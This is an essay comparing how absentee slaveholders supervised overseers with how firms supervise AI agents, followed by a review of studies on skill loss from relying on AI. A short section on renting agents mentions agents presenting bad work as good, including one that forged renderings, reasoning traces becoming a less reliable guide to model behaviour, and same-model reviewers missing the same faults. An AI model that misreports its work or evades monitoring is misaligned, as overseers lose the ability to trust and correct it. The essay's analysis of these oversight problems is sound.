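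Columella designed the farmhouse to make cheating harder. The overseer lived beside the entrance, where he could see everyone who came and went, and a steward lived above the entrance, where he could watch the overseer. The other slaves lived close together so that each would see the others' diligence or neglect. Columella also repeated a remark by the writer Cornelius Celsus that an illiterate overseer brings his master money more often than his account book. Such a man can't falsify the accounts himself, and he is afraid to ask someone else, who would then know about the fraud.

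Columella thought an owner who couldn't visit his land should lease it to a free tenant. A tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps whatever he grows beyond it, so the owner no longer has to know how much that is. Columella recommended this especially for grain, because a tenant can do grain land little harm but can ruin vines and trees. A neglected vineyard may take years to recover, and the tenant may have left by then.

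### How much of the complaint was true

In his preface, Columella complains more broadly that Romans had handed farming over to their worst slaves, "as if to a hangman for punishment," in a passage Hodgkinson quotes in *The Romans could teach us about soils and climate change*. Columella says their ancestors had been proud to farm. His example is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans called from his plough in 458 BC to rescue an army, and who went back to his oxen after winning.

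Wealthy Romans had a reason to tell this story whether or not farming had declined. According to *Overseeing the Republic*, a conference paper on Roman political ideology, they liked to present themselves as small working farmers, although by the mid-first century BC they were absentee owners who relied on slaves and overseers. Lamenting the change let them claim the old virtues without farming themselves. Complaints about absent owners were also much older than Columella, who cites the Carthaginian Mago's advice that anyone buying a farm should sell his house in town. The complaint is therefore poor evidence that owners had recently become worse.

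Historians can also misread what these authors say about slaves. Many have concluded from a few passages that chained gangs normally worked Roman farms. Roth (2011), in *Men without hope*, argues that they misunderstood the term "chained slave". Roman sellers had to declare whether an owner had ever chained a slave as a punishment, which lowered the price, and the term became a label for anyone with that history. When Pliny the Younger wrote that he kept no chained slaves, he was explaining why equipping his tenants would be expensive, not describing how anyone worked. Roth also finds a good deal of nostalgia in what writers of the early Empire say about farm slaves.

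Columella's list of frauds is easier to believe than his preface, because he gives practical remedies for them and includes details, such as padded seed bills, that a moral lament wouldn't need. He was also unlike the ignorant owners he described. He consulted his slaves about new work, partly to find out how able each of them was, and noticed that they worked more willingly when he had taken their advice. He also blamed masters for dishonest overseers, since a master could remove them. But neither he nor Cato recorded how much absent owners lost. Their manuals show what an owner had to worry about, but not whether slavery made most owners incompetent.

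### Absentee planters in the Caribbean

By the late eighteenth century many owners of Caribbean sugar estates lived in Britain. They gave legal authority over their property to an agent on the island, called an attorney, who supervised the overseers. In *The Fall of the Planter Class in the British Caribbean* (1928), the American historian Lowell Ragatz argued that this arrangement helped ruin them. In his account, attorneys looked after their own interests, kept to wasteful methods and wore out the soil, while the owners spent the income in England and learned little about sugar.

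The way owners paid attorneys makes this plausible. Many attorneys earned a commission on the crop, often 5 or 6 percent of its value. If an attorney spent £1,100 on supplies and additional slaves to produce an extra £1,000 worth of sugar, he would earn another £60 at 6 percent, and the owner would lose £160. An owner in London would see a larger shipment and might not discover for years that it had cost more than it brought in.

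Barry Higman, a historian of Jamaica, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Plantation Jamaica, 1750–1850* (2005). He studied how attorneys ran estates and found that they were generally capable managers who served the owners' interests. One of his main examples is Simon Taylor, who managed the Golden Grove estate for Chaloner Arcedeckne, an owner living in England, and wrote to him regularly about the weather, the crop and the repairs. Taylor had grown up in Jamaica, owned estates himself and knew far more about sugar than Arcedeckne did, so Golden Grove would probably not have done better if Arcedeckne had moved back and taken charge.

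Taylor became one of the richest men in Jamaica, perhaps because he was very good at his work, because he profited too much from other people's estates, or both. But Higman's view fits the wider evidence better. Ragatz dated the planters' decline from 1763, whereas Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave colonies were still growing in value when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, the sugar economy kept expanding under absentee management for more than forty years after 1763.

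These managers were capable only by the owners' standards. An attorney could keep an estate profitable for decades while more of the enslaved people on it died than were born. Deaths exceeded births among enslaved people in Jamaica as a whole, and until 1807 planters made up the difference by buying captives from Africa.

### Slaveholders as managers

Distance also led owners to demand better records. In *Accounting for Slavery* (2018), the historian Caitlin Rosenthal describes the regular reports that Caribbean estates sent to Britain, which showed how many people worked at each task and how the numbers of slaves and livestock changed. Large estates had several levels of management, from the attorney down through overseers and bookkeepers to enslaved drivers, well before American railroads developed similar hierarchies. Rosenthal argues that slaveholders were often sophisticated managers,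 and that slavery made some of their methods possible. Because slaves couldn't quit, an owner could compare the same person's work over months or years. Such records were much less useful to a factory whose workers kept leaving.

Southern planters often worried about their overseers in the advice they published for one another in farm journals. Overcoming Bias' *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* summarizes a 1980 collection of these writings, *Advice Among Masters*. Few overseers had a share in the profits. Since they changed jobs often, many owners feared that a share would tempt them to overwork enslaved people for one large crop and then leave. Even without a share, an overseer could impress the owner with a big harvest, because the harvest was easier to see than lasting harm to the people who had picked it.

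Thomas Affleck, a Scottish-born nurseryman and planter in Mississippi, sold a partial solution. From the late 1840s he published the *Plantation Record and Account Book*, a volume of printed forms for recording each day's events, the cotton each person picked, births and deaths, tools and supplies, and the value of every enslaved person at the start and end of the year. A planter could use these figures to work out his annual profit, including any change in the value of the people he owned. In his instructions, Affleck told overseers that a good crop meant first of all more slaves in better condition, and he put the cotton last.

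Suppose a planter values 50 enslaved people at $600 each, or $30,000 in total. Under one overseer, the cotton sells for $8,000 and the valuations stay the same. Another overseer drives people harder and produces cotton worth $8,800, but by December one person has died, several are ill or injured, and the total valuation has dropped to $28,500. If the planter considers only the harvest, the second overseer looks $800 better, but subtracting the $1,500 drop in valuation shows that this overseer left the planter $700 worse off than the first.

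The account book recorded a death only as a loss to the owner, and rising prices could hide even that loss. If the market price of slaves rose by 5 percent that year, the people valued at $28,500 would be valued at $29,925, almost the original total. A planter who looked only at the totals could conclude that nothing had happened. Rosenthal notes that planters calculated appreciation and depreciation on human beings when few factories did so for their machines.

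Other owners relied on written rules. *Columella and the Difficulties of Management in Ancient Rome* (Gonzalez, 2022) reproduces those of William J. Minor, a Louisiana sugar planter. Minor ordered his overseers not to cut the skin when whipping people, and not to threaten them, because threats made them unhappy and sometimes led them to run away. The enslaved driver had to report any wrongdoing he saw, even by people not under his orders. Minor's overseers watched the workers and his drivers watched everyone, much as Columella's steward had watched the overseer. The rules show what Minor feared, but not whether anyone obeyed them.

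Rosenthal's evidence refutes the idea that owning slaves made people incapable of careful business, since some of the largest slaveholders were among the most careful record keepers of their time. Olmstead and Rhode's picking records also prove that some large planters measured work in great detail. But most slaveholders owned fewer than ten people and had no need for an overseer or a book of printed forms, and good records don't show that planters managed better than free farmers.

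### What slaveholders didn't have to learn

Slaveholders mostly learned to measure, plan and assign work. They had much less practice at persuading people to take a job or stay in one. They argued against letting slaves visit neighboring plantations partly because people who learned of more lenient rules nearby would be less willing to accept their own. An employer of free workers can't prevent that comparison, so he has to offer something better or at least explain why he doesn't.

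Some owners also refused to listen to slaves' complaints about overseers. This protected the overseer's authority, but it cut the owner off from the people who knew most about what the overseer was doing. Free workers can quit over a bad foreman, and an owner who loses half a crew will probably ask why. Slaves could run away, as Minor knew, but they risked a whipping or worse.

Slaveholders did have to hire and keep overseers, most of whom were free men. This gave them some familiarity with the labor market, though a planter who needed one overseer for 50 slaves hired someone only every year or two. After emancipation, planters had to bargain with all their workers. Rosenthal describes how freed people negotiated, moved and refused gang labor, and how planters found it much harder to keep detailed records of individual output. Planters tried to hold workers through annual contracts, debt,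 and the vagrancy and anti-enticement laws that Jung and Yoon studied.

Former masters may have used coercion because they had never learned persuasion, but coercion was also cheaper for them, and employers who had never owned slaves benefited from the same laws. The history would look much the same if planters had known how to attract workers and preferred not to pay for it.

### A company that doubled its output

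*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through a similar change in how much of the work its people could see. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He would measure output by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

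The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Two other methods gave an average effect of only 14 to 18 percent, though they probably understate a gain that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

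Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and many of the remaining reviews consisted of a click on the approval button.

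For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those totals, people commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so they gave detailed attention to more changes than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

This had no obvious effect on quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures catch only problems that someone notices soon, so they would miss an undiscovered security hole, or code that works today but that nobody will understand in three years. The company's target had the same weakness as a planter's harvest, because it counted finished pull requests and didn't show that people were reading less of the code.

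Managers had the largest proportional increase in output, about 86 percent, which goes against the picture of owners who drift away from the work, although the study included only 42 managers. He et al. suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. AI seems to have brought some of them back to programming, much as Columella wanted landowners back on their farms. Pull requests can't show whether these managers understood the code they submitted.

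### What supervisors learn and forget

Developers may also have been learning to direct AI. Their estimated gain grew from 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine. But the models improved over the same period, and productive developers may have used them more, so it's unclear from the study how much of the gain came from practice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. In research they review, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some became so distant from the code that they had trouble fixing even simple faults. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983,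 observing that operators get less practice as an automated system does more, yet have to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiment, and some of their evidence comes from users' own reports or from other kinds of automation. Experiments on skill loss make the argument more plausible, but they mostly study people doing a task with help. They don't measure whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer mistakes than at the start.

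At a large enough scale, even a skilled and alert supervisor can't read all the work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how AI translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days while one engineer supervised. To read that much code in that time, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. Supervision at that scale has to rely mainly on tests. A translation is unusually easy to test because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a computer can compare them. Someone who asks for a completely new program has no existing one to compare it with.

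### Distance without an ocean

Absent owners had trouble because they couldn't see the work or couldn't judge it. Slavery made this worse by giving workers good reasons to hide things and no safe way to report an overseer. But slavery wasn't the underlying cause, since Jamaican attorneys were free men and shareholders have much the same difficulty with salaried executives. Obedient workers don't solve the problem, because a field hand who does exactly what a dishonest overseer orders doesn't help the owner.

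AI agents differ from overseers in ways that should help a firm that rents them. An agent gains nothing by stealing grain, and the firm can record everything it does, give the same job to two agents, or include a task whose answer the firm already knows. But agents can present bad work as good, as the one that forged renderings did. Supervisors can read the reasoning that models write as they work, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Celsus had a similar worry about written accounts, and preferred overseers who couldn't write because they were less able to falsify them.

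Using one AI system to check another resembles a slaveholder's use of a steward to check an overseer. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and a reviewing system catches 80 percent of the faults, missing ten. A second reviewer that also catches 80 percent would leave only two if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If both reviewers are copies of the same model, they may miss the same ten, even without the kind of conspiracy a slaveholder feared between steward and overseer.

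The harder problem for a renting firm is judging work it doesn't understand. Ischomachus could judge his bailiff's work because he had taught the man everything he needed to know. A small shop that rents an agent to prepare its taxes gets one trained by the developer, and it may be renting the agent because nobody there understands taxes. The owner can see that the agent filed the return on time but not whether it claimed the right deductions. The developer knows more about the agent but nothing about the shop, and the public has to trust both.

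Columella's advice to lease distant land suggests a solution. The shop could pay an accountant who uses AI agents and promises to cover any penalties, so the accountant has to worry about mistakes. That works if mistakes are discovered while the accountant is still in business and can pay. It works less well for software that a company will depend on for twenty years, just as leasing suited grain better than vines.

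People who direct agents practice some of the skills shown in planters' account books, such as dividing up work and measuring results. Like planters, they get less practice at hiring, persuading and keeping people, because an agent doesn't need a reason to take the job or stay in it. Planters could do without those skills until slavery ended, but firms still need them because their agents need people to work with them, and those people can leave.

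## Skills lost when others do the work

In his twenty-seventh letter, Seneca describes Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman who wanted to seem learned but had such a bad memory that he would forget the name of Achilles or Ulysses. Sabinus bought one slave who knew Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and nine more for the nine lyric poets, and said each had cost him 100,000 sesterces. At dinner they fed him lines to recite, but he often got stuck in the middle of one. He still believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. A guest named Satellius Quadratus mocked this belief by urging Sabinus, who was frail, to take up wrestling because he owned so many healthy slaves.

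The encyclopedist Pliny the Elder made a similar complaint in book 29 of his *Natural History*, while attacking Romans who trusted Greek doctors with their health. He wrote that they walked with other people's feet, recognized acquaintances with other people's eyes, greeted them from other people's memory, and kept only their pleasures as their own. He meant that litter bearers carried them and slaves told them the names of people they met.

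Both men were scolding their fellow Romans, and neither shows that slaves had made anyone less able. Sabinus had a bad memory before he bought his experts, though they gave him less reason to improve it. Pliny's complaint could apply to a senator who had once remembered names but got out of practice, or to one who had never learned to. The first has lost a skill and may get it back quickly, while the second has to learn it from the beginning and may not know what he is missing.

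### Slaveholding families after emancipation

Emancipation in 1865 was a natural test of what slave owners could do without the people they had enslaved. The clearest evidence that they lacked skills comes from housework. In *Out of the House of Bondage* (2008), the historian Thavolia Glymph uses diaries, letters and the testimony of formerly enslaved people to follow plantation households through the change. Many former mistresses found they didn't know how to cook a meal or do the laundry, because enslaved women had always done it. Gertrude Thomas, a wealthy planter's wife in Georgia, wrote in her diary that she could remember drying dishes only once or twice before.

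Most of these women had never had the skills, so they hadn't lost them. They also came from the richer families, whereas on a farm with one or two slaves, the owner's wife usually did much of the housework herself. And some women disliked the work more than they found it difficult. Eliza Andrews, another Georgian, complained in her journal that sweeping and dusting were a waste of time for people capable of better things. Families who could afford it hired freedwomen, who could now leave or refuse to do the washing on top of the cooking. Other women learned to do the work themselves. Thomas even began teaching school for pay in 1878, when her husband was deep in debt.

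Housework takes months to learn, but running a business or keeping a family prosperous might depend on abilities that take much longer. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) compared white Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Suppose two families were each worth $20,000, one with $15,000 in slaves and $5,000 in land, and the other with the reverse. Ignoring other losses from the war, emancipation would have left the first with $5,000 and the second with $15,000. If relying on slaves had also made the first family less capable, its sons should have had trouble catching up.

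Households that had owned more slaves were substantially poorer in 1870 than households that had once been equally rich, but their sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Ager and colleagues reported in a 2019 working paper that the grandsons did better than their counterparts in education and occupation, but in the published article they claim only that the grandsons caught up. The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so comparisons of later generations rely on other signs of success, such as occupation and, in 1940, schooling.

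The recovery doesn't prove that the families had kept their skills. Sons of slaveholders often married into other former slaveholding families, and Ager and colleagues think these connections may have helped them more than business skills learned from their fathers. A man with little talent for business could still get a job or a loan from a father-in-law who owned a store. Sons who were small children in 1865 also grew up without slaves and had to learn things that their fathers hadn't. And many families in the comparison group had owned slaves too, so a loss of ability that affected both groups equally might not show up in the study. The study is good evidence against a lasting decline in slaveholding families, but we can learn little from it about how capable the former masters were in 1866.

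Where slavery did leave owners unable to do something, it was because someone else had always done it for them. A paid cook would have left Gertrude Thomas just as ignorant of cooking. So this effect needs neither ownership nor force, and it could easily carry over to AI. It could also reach far more people. Few Romans had 100,000 sesterces to spend on a slave who knew Homer, but *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI.

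### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced such a system. The doctors had it on only some days, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

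*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced. Afterward, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, about six in every hundred patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

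But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other researchers' objections to the study. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although they probably would have if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

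A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three phases. AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, raising their rate from 31.9 to 39.5 percent. Their rate was 36.3 percent once AI was removed, but after adjustment for differences between patients, it was almost the same as in the first phase.

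Yuichi Mori, a co-author, also worked on the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the Polish researchers thought constant exposure to AI could make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they had to decide alone. Such a lapse of attention could end soon after the AI is gone, while a lost ability to recognize adenomas would take longer to restore.

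The Norwegian result offers limited reassurance. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error also allows for a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 percent among these doctors, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Together, the studies make it plausible that experts do worse on their days without AI, but they don't establish that a few months of use destroys expertise.

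Skill loss is easier to believe after much longer use. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study, by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Students and programmers who didn't learn

Experiments on people who are still learning are more convincing, because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced on their own, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Some classes practiced with only their notes and textbook. Others had an open chatbot based on OpenAI's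 GPT-4, and others had a tutor based on the same model that gave hints but held back the answer.

Students with the open chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent lower on the exam. Those with the guided tutor scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same as the students without AI on the exam. In an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students without AI averaged only 28 points out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. The open chatbot raised practice scores to 42 but reduced exam scores to about 27.

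When the researchers sent the chatbot the students' most common message, a request for the answer, it got the problem right only 51 percent of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores, because students did not do much worse on exam problems that resembled the ones it usually got wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch and skipped the thinking that practice requires. Students with the open chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

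Adults who already know a field can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. On average, the AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

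Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
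| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three groups scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The groups are tiny, though. Participants also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them what the quiz tested.

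In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Here too, people chose whether to ask, and weaker players may have been more likely to want help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), board-game players with AI advice finished with about 27 of the 64 discs, compared with about 22 for players without it. The advantage largely disappeared in later rounds without AI, and those who had done best with AI tended to do worst alone. They still rated their own success higher than players who had never had help.

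Getting help may also make people give up sooner. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomized experiments in mathematics and reading by Liu and colleagues, who found that immediately after a short period of AI assistance, people persisted less and did worse when working alone. Nobody knows how long this lasts, because almost all of these experiments cover only one or a few sessions. A student who learned less in one class could make it up in the next.

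### Beginners who kept what they learned

AI has also taught people skills that they could still use when it stopped working. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. It read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Beginners gained the most, and after two months with the assistant they did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

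Technical faults sometimes shut down the AI assistant for a few minutes or hours. During these failures, workers' chats were still 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the company introduced it, a sign that they had learned from its suggestions rather than merely copied them. Workers who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only people who had followed its suggestions closely kept this advantage.

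Those estimates are rough because failures were rare. Customers may also have brought different problems at those times, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how long chats took during a failure but not whether the worker solved the problem. Still, the advantage grew over several months, which looks like learning, because simple dependence on the assistant would not produce that growth.

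Smaller studies also find some benefits. In a randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people answered questions without AI about a task they had just finished. Earlier access to AI did no measurable harm, and it modestly helped those with less education. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

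Following AI closely helped the support workers but harmed the students. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that feedback explains the difference. A support worker who sends a suggested reply sees at once how the customer reacts, and then handles another customer with a similar problem. A student who copies the answer to an equation learns only the answer. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it also fits the programmers, since those who questioned the assistant about its code did much better than those who just pasted it. The kind of skill may also matter, because a support worker can reuse a good phrase she remembers, but a student can't solve a new equation by remembering the answer to an old one.

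### When delegation locks in

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to explore what happens to someone who uses AI for years, which short experiments can't show. In the model, a person does some of a stream of similar tasks and gives the rest to AI. Practice improves the person's skill, and delegation lets it fade. After comparing the results, the person delegates more if the AI did better and less if it did worse. So low skill leads to more delegation, which leads to less practice and even lower skill.

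Let θ be the person's skill, from 0 to 1, a the AI's skill, and p the share of tasks the person delegates. The expected loss on a task, meaning how far the result falls short of perfect, is (1 − θ)² if the person does it and (1 − a)² if the AI does. Skill and delegation then change over time as follows:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Δ measures how quickly unused skill fades, and κ measures how quickly people adjust their habits. In the first equation, the term with (1 − p) is what the person learns from practice, and the term with Δ is what they forget. In the second equation, delegation grows whenever the person's loss is larger than the AI's.

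Huang and Vishnoi's main example uses Δ = 2, κ = 3 and an AI skill of 0.5. With these values, a person with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36, against 0.25 for the AI, so she starts delegating more. At that level of skill, she keeps improving as long as she delegates less than about 43 percent of her tasks. If her skill passes 0.5 before she delegates too much, her own work becomes better than the AI's, and she gradually stops delegating. If she delegates too much first, her skill begins to fall, the AI looks better by comparison, and she delegates even more.

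A person becomes locked into delegating once her skill is below the AI's and she practices too little to offset what she forgets. From then on, her declining skill and increasing delegation reinforce each other. The outcome can depend on where she starts. With these values, someone who begins with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 20 percent of her tasks eventually becomes fully skilled, while someone with the same skill who delegates 30 percent ends up delegating everything. If the AI's skill is 0.7, the person who starts at 20 percent also ends up delegating everything, because she has to improve much more before her work is better than the AI's. This is why Huang and Vishnoi conclude that better AI puts more people at risk, and beginners most of all.

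In the model, delegating a fixed share of work is much less dangerous. Someone who always delegated 30 percent would settle at a skill of about 0.54. The person who starts at 30 percent loses all her skill only because she keeps changing how much she delegates, based on what looks better at the moment. She would avoid this loss by always doing certain tasks alone, even when the AI would do them better.

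Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, and some of its conclusions depend on generous assumptions about people. They prove that AI users eventually get worse results than they would have without AI, but this is partly because anyone in the model who practices long enough becomes perfect, while the AI never does. If an AI is better at a task than any person could become, delegating the task gives better results permanently, even though the person ends up unskilled. In the main version, unused skill also fades to nothing. In a variant where people learn from the AI's work, their skill settles at a fraction of the AI's, such as half if they learn as fast as they forget.

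In other ways the model may be too optimistic. It assumes that people delegate only when the results are better, but saving effort is tempting even when it doesn't improve the work. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the best support workers followed more and more AI suggestions even though these slightly lowered the quality of their chats. In Shen and Tamkin's first trials, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after a stricter warning. In the model, people who overestimate AI are also more likely to get stuck, and the Turkish students overestimated how much it was teaching them.

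### Papers their authors can't explain

Mathematicians and computer scientists can now take credit for knowledge they lack, as Sabinus did. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 for the next one.

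The committee allows authors to use AI but wants them to know what their papers say. Sabinus would have failed such a test, because he couldn't get through a line of Homer even with a slave prompting him. A modern author can pass more easily by asking AI for a clear script and recording it as often as he likes. Answers to an expert's live questions would be harder to fake, but with more than 1,600 submissions, asking them would take far more of the reviewers' time.

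A computer can check a proof that its author doesn't understand, so the lack of understanding doesn't necessarily harm the paper. But it leaves the author less able to do what people expect of him afterward, such as teaching the method to students, noticing that it would solve another problem, or telling a reviewer why the result matters. It also makes a publication weaker evidence of ability. A university that hires someone for papers he can't explain is crediting him with learning he hasn't shown, which Sabinus wanted his guests to do and they did not.

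### When a lost skill matters

People have long given up skills when something else made them unnecessary. Writing reduced the need to memorize poems, and few people now regret being unable to make their own shoes. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that outside aids have mostly reorganized human thinking rather than weakened it, and that the danger comes from delegating without deciding which skills to keep. One way to decide is to ask whether a person needs the skill to judge the work, to recover if the help disappears, or to live well.

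The most common reason to worry about losing skills is that people need them to judge AI's work. The programmers who used AI did worst at finding errors, a skill they would need to supervise AI agents. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives this as a reason to worry about people who learn to program with AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers, in which those with AI did better on 18 consulting tasks but were 19 percent less likely to solve a problem chosen because the AI got it wrong. These people hadn't lost any skill, but they trusted a bad answer. Someone who had never learned the subject would be even less likely to notice the mistake. This reason gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes, though, and for some tasks another program can already check the result better than a person can.

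Keeping up a skill that people need only if they lose access to AI is like buying insurance. Suppose an accountant spends 20 hours a year, worth $2,000, preparing tax returns by hand to stay in practice. If being out of practice would cost her firm $50,000 whenever the software was unavailable for a season, those hours pay off only if such outages happen more than once every 25 years. They are worth less if she could relearn quickly. The former mistresses in Georgia needed to cook within days, and they could learn fairly soon, partly because the freedwomen around them knew how. But a hospital couldn't train a surgeon in a week, and if a whole generation never learned a skill, beginners might have nobody to teach them.

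Seneca cared most about whether people need a skill to live well, which is harder to measure. He ended the story of Sabinus by saying that nobody can borrow or buy a sound mind. Sabinus's slaves could supply a correct line of Homer, but they couldn't enjoy the poem for him, just as they couldn't improve his health by wrestling. Similarly, even if AI produces excellent translations, music or advice, a person who wanted to speak a friend's language, play the piano or think through a moral decision still can't.

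Owners differ in their reasons for preserving human skills. A firm that rents agents needs enough skill to judge their work and perhaps to keep working if the service is interrupted, but it has little reason to care whether its employees enjoy thinking. It may not pay for training that would make an employee a better judge of AI in ten years if she is likely to leave in two. The public bears most of the harm if people in general become less capable, and no single employer can do much to prevent it.

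### Teachers who don't take orders

AI can be a patient and knowledgeable teacher, and the guided tutor in Turkey shows that a few instructions can remove most of the harm. The tutor based its hints on teachers' notes, which gave the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students usually made. It prevented a loss on the exam but did not produce a gain.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had a similar result with a different method, feedback meant to make people think about how they were using an AI assistant and whether they were handing over the part they needed to learn. They relied on the AI for fewer answers, and afterward they did about as well without it as people who had never had it. According to the study, earlier assistants that held back answers had also prevented losses but produced no gains over working without AI. So designers know how to stop AI from getting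 in the way of learning, at least for an hour or two, but they have less evidence that it teaches better than ordinary practice. The best sign that it can is the support workers, who learned over months on the job.

The guided tutor worked because it didn't give students the answers most of them wanted. An open chatbot is more obedient, and that was the problem here, because students asked for the answer and got it. Roman slaveholders had some experience of this problem. Many used enslaved Greeks to teach their children, so slavery could spread learning as well as make it unnecessary. But according to the biographer Plutarch, Cato taught his own son to read even though he owned an accomplished schoolmaster named Chilo. He didn't think a slave should scold his son or pull the boy's ear when he was slow to learn, and he didn't want his son to owe a slave for something as important as his education.

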